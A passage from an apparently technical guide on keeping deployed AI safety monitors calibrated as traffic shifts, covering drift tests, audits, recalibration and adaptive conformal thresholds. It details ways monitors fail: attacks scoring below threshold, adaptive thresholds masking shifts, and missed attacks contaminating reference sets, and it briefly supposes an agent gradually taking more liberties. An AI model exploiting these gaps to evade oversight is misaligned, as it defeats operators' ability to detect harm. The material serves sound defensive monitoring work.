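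A steady flag rate can hide changes in both legitimate use and attacks. If frustrated security professionals leave, false alarms may fall from 50 to 20 a day while a new group of attackers adds 30 true alarms, which keeps the total at 50. A new kind of attack also leaves the rate unchanged if it scores below the threshold.

### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of cases could plausibly come from the same source. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of cases at or below each value x in a recent sample with the share in a reference sample, and takes the largest gap:

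D = max over x of | F_recent(x) − F_reference(x) |

The operator can apply it to prompt length, number of turns or the monitor's own scores, and use similar tests for languages, products and embeddings. A test on prompt length would have given early warning of the change that disrupted Gemini's probes.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) applied the test to the scores of four safety classifiers, comparing the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference. In 86.8% of 800 trials, the test raised an alarm only after the traffic changed and raised none on a matching stream with no change. With the 100-score window, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the change.

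These trials were easier than real monitoring because most switched abruptly from harmless prompts to harmful ones, and gradual changes in legitimate use are harder to detect. The test's false alarms also rose 5.4-fold on benign traffic from several sources unless Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic. In a simulation where a steady 4% of prompts had changed, a CUSUM chart detected the change after about 930 prompts, whereas the windowed test was reliable only when at least 20% had changed.

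With a lot of traffic, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect trivial changes and still miss important ones. For two samples of n cases each, a gap larger than about 1.36 × √(2/n) is statistically significant at the 5% level. That is 0.19 for 100 cases but only 0.006 for 100,000, so a busy service will find statistically significant changes that don't matter. Yet if the FPR rose from 0.05% to 0.5% and the lower scores stayed as they were, the gap would be only 0.0045 and the test would probably miss it, while the count on the flag chart would rise from 50 to 500. An operator needs the test to monitor the bulk of the traffic and the chart to monitor the few cases above the threshold.

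### Auditing and recalibrating

Charts and tests can't identify which cases are harmful, so people also need to regularly audit random samples of flagged and unflagged cases. Preferably, they should include extra unflagged cases from new products and unfamiliar topics.

Model-made labels can make a small audit more useful. The operator has a model label a large sample, has people label part of it, and uses the disagreements to correct the model's estimate for the whole sample. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses this approach to track how often a question-answering model is wrong. In one test, the error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for the alternative method tested. This modest gain depends on the labelling model being reasonably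 accurate. For a safety monitor, the labelling model may well be unreliable on the same cases as the monitor.

Before each release of a new model version, the operator can recalibrate as follows:

1. Run the new version on the stored benign prompts and on a stored set of attacks. The old activations and scores are no use for this, so the operator needs permission to keep the text.
2. Measure the FPR and TPR at the old threshold. Because the prompts are the same as before, any difference comes from the model and not from the users.
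3. Set a new threshold by the conformal rule, using recent benign cases that people have labelled under the current policy.
4. Check the TPR for each attack family at the new threshold. If it has dropped, retrain the probe, because moving the threshold can't restore a distinction that the scores no longer make.
5. Run the monitor in shadow deployment and compare its flag rate with the forecast before it starts to block anything.

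Between releases, an operator could recalibrate whenever the traffic has shifted far enough. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a study of limits on agents' tool calls, found that fixed thresholds exceeded their budget more often as the shift grew, while recalibrating for a small shift needlessly made the agents less useful. It suggests measuring the total variation distance between old and new traffic, which is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event. The operator recalibrates when this distance nears the point at which the old threshold would exceed its budget.

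This rule is reasonable for a false-positive budget of several percent but too crude for very small budgets. The FPR can rise by as much as the distance between the old and new benign traffic, so a distance of one percentage point could raise the FPR from 0.05% to 1.05%. Nobody can measure the distance precisely enough to rule that out, and it is easier to count false alarms directly.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

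Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose updating the threshold after every case. They designed the method for prediction ranges, and tested it on stock prices through events like the 2008 financial crisis. Applied to a monitor, the rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ (α − errₜ)

where α is the budget, αₜ is the working budget that sets the threshold for benign case t, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the monitor wrongly flagged the case and 0 if it didn't. With a budget of 1% and the researchers' step size of 0.005, a false alarm cuts the working budget from 1% to 0.505%, which raises the threshold. Each benign case that passes adds back 0.005 percentage points, so 99 of them restore it.

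Over T cases, the share of errors is guaranteed to be close to the budget:

| average error − α | ≤ ( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (γT)

This guarantee holds however the traffic changes, but it covers only the average, and a monitor can reach the right average while being useless. With a budget of 0.05% and the same step size, one false alarm takes the working budget below zero, and the monitor then flags nothing for about the next 1,800 benign cases. A step of 0.00005 avoids that, but the guarantee then needs about 200 million cases to bring the average within 0.01 percentage points of the budget, which takes five and a half years at 100,000 cases a day. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a later version that doesn't require knowing the size of the shift in advance, so choosing the step size involves less guesswork.

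Every update also needs the true label. To estimate an FPR when harm is rare, the operator can treat unflagged cases as benign with little error and have people label only the 50 or so flags a day. Those labels may arrive hours or days late, but skipping them would be dangerous. If the software counted every flag as a false alarm, a wave of attacks would raise the threshold even though the monitor was flagging them correctly.

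Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, reduce the need for labels by requesting them at random. Their method either makes a prediction about a case or sends it for labelling, and receives no feedback on its predictions. They tested it on sorting prompts into one safe and 13 harmful categories. Each prediction is a set of categories meant to include the correct one. The method used labels for about 5% of prompts, but its sets were not much larger than those from Gibbs and Candès's method, which used every label.

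The guarantee is much weaker than that result. With 8,584 prompts and 32 possible thresholds, it allows the share of correct sets to be as much as 23 percentage points below the target. It also assumes that nobody chooses their prompts in response to the monitor's decisions, as a persistent attacker would. The method controls how often the set includes the right category rather than the FPR, so an operator would have to adapt it.

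An adaptive threshold can also hide the change it corrects for. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested a question-answering system and found that a shift in the questions roughly quadrupled the error rate of a fixed threshold. The adaptive method's error rate barely changed, so an operator who watched only that rate would have seen little sign of the shift. A simple remedy is to chart the threshold itself and investigate large changes.

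### When harm becomes part of normal

Recalibration assumes that the new cases labeled benign really are benign. If the operator takes them from whatever the monitor recently let through, every attack it missed goes into the sample as normal traffic. This may raise the next threshold, or widen the range that a one-class detector treats as normal, so more attacks of the same kind get through to the next sample. The drift can happen slowly, without anyone intending it, and each step may look like routine maintenance. The same can happen with an agent that gradually takes more liberties, if its recent runs define what is normal for it.

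Detectors differ in how much contamination they tolerate. When failures made up 30% of the reference, Naagarajan and Streif's activation detector still worked, but the AUROC of a detector that compared the text of runs fell from 0.857 to 0.753. The text detector gives each run a single entry in the reference, so every failed run added its unusual wording.

The main safeguard is a fixed, trusted set of benign and harmful cases that people have checked. This set should never take in live traffic automatically, and every new threshold or reference set must pass a test on it before release. If the updated monitor misses harmful cases it used to catch, the operator should reject the update until someone finds out why. Limiting how far a threshold can move without a person's approval also helps, as does keeping earlier versions to go back to.

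A fixed set can't replace recent data, because benign cases from 2026 will be of little use for estimating the FPR on products that launch in 2028. The operator needs a second set of recent, labelled cases to keep the FPR within its limit, and uses the fixed set to check that the monitor still detects the harms it detected before. The operator can add new kinds of legitimate use to the fixed set, but only after someone has reviewed them against the policy. When the two sets call for different thresholds, a person should decide whether to accept more false alarms or more missed attacks.
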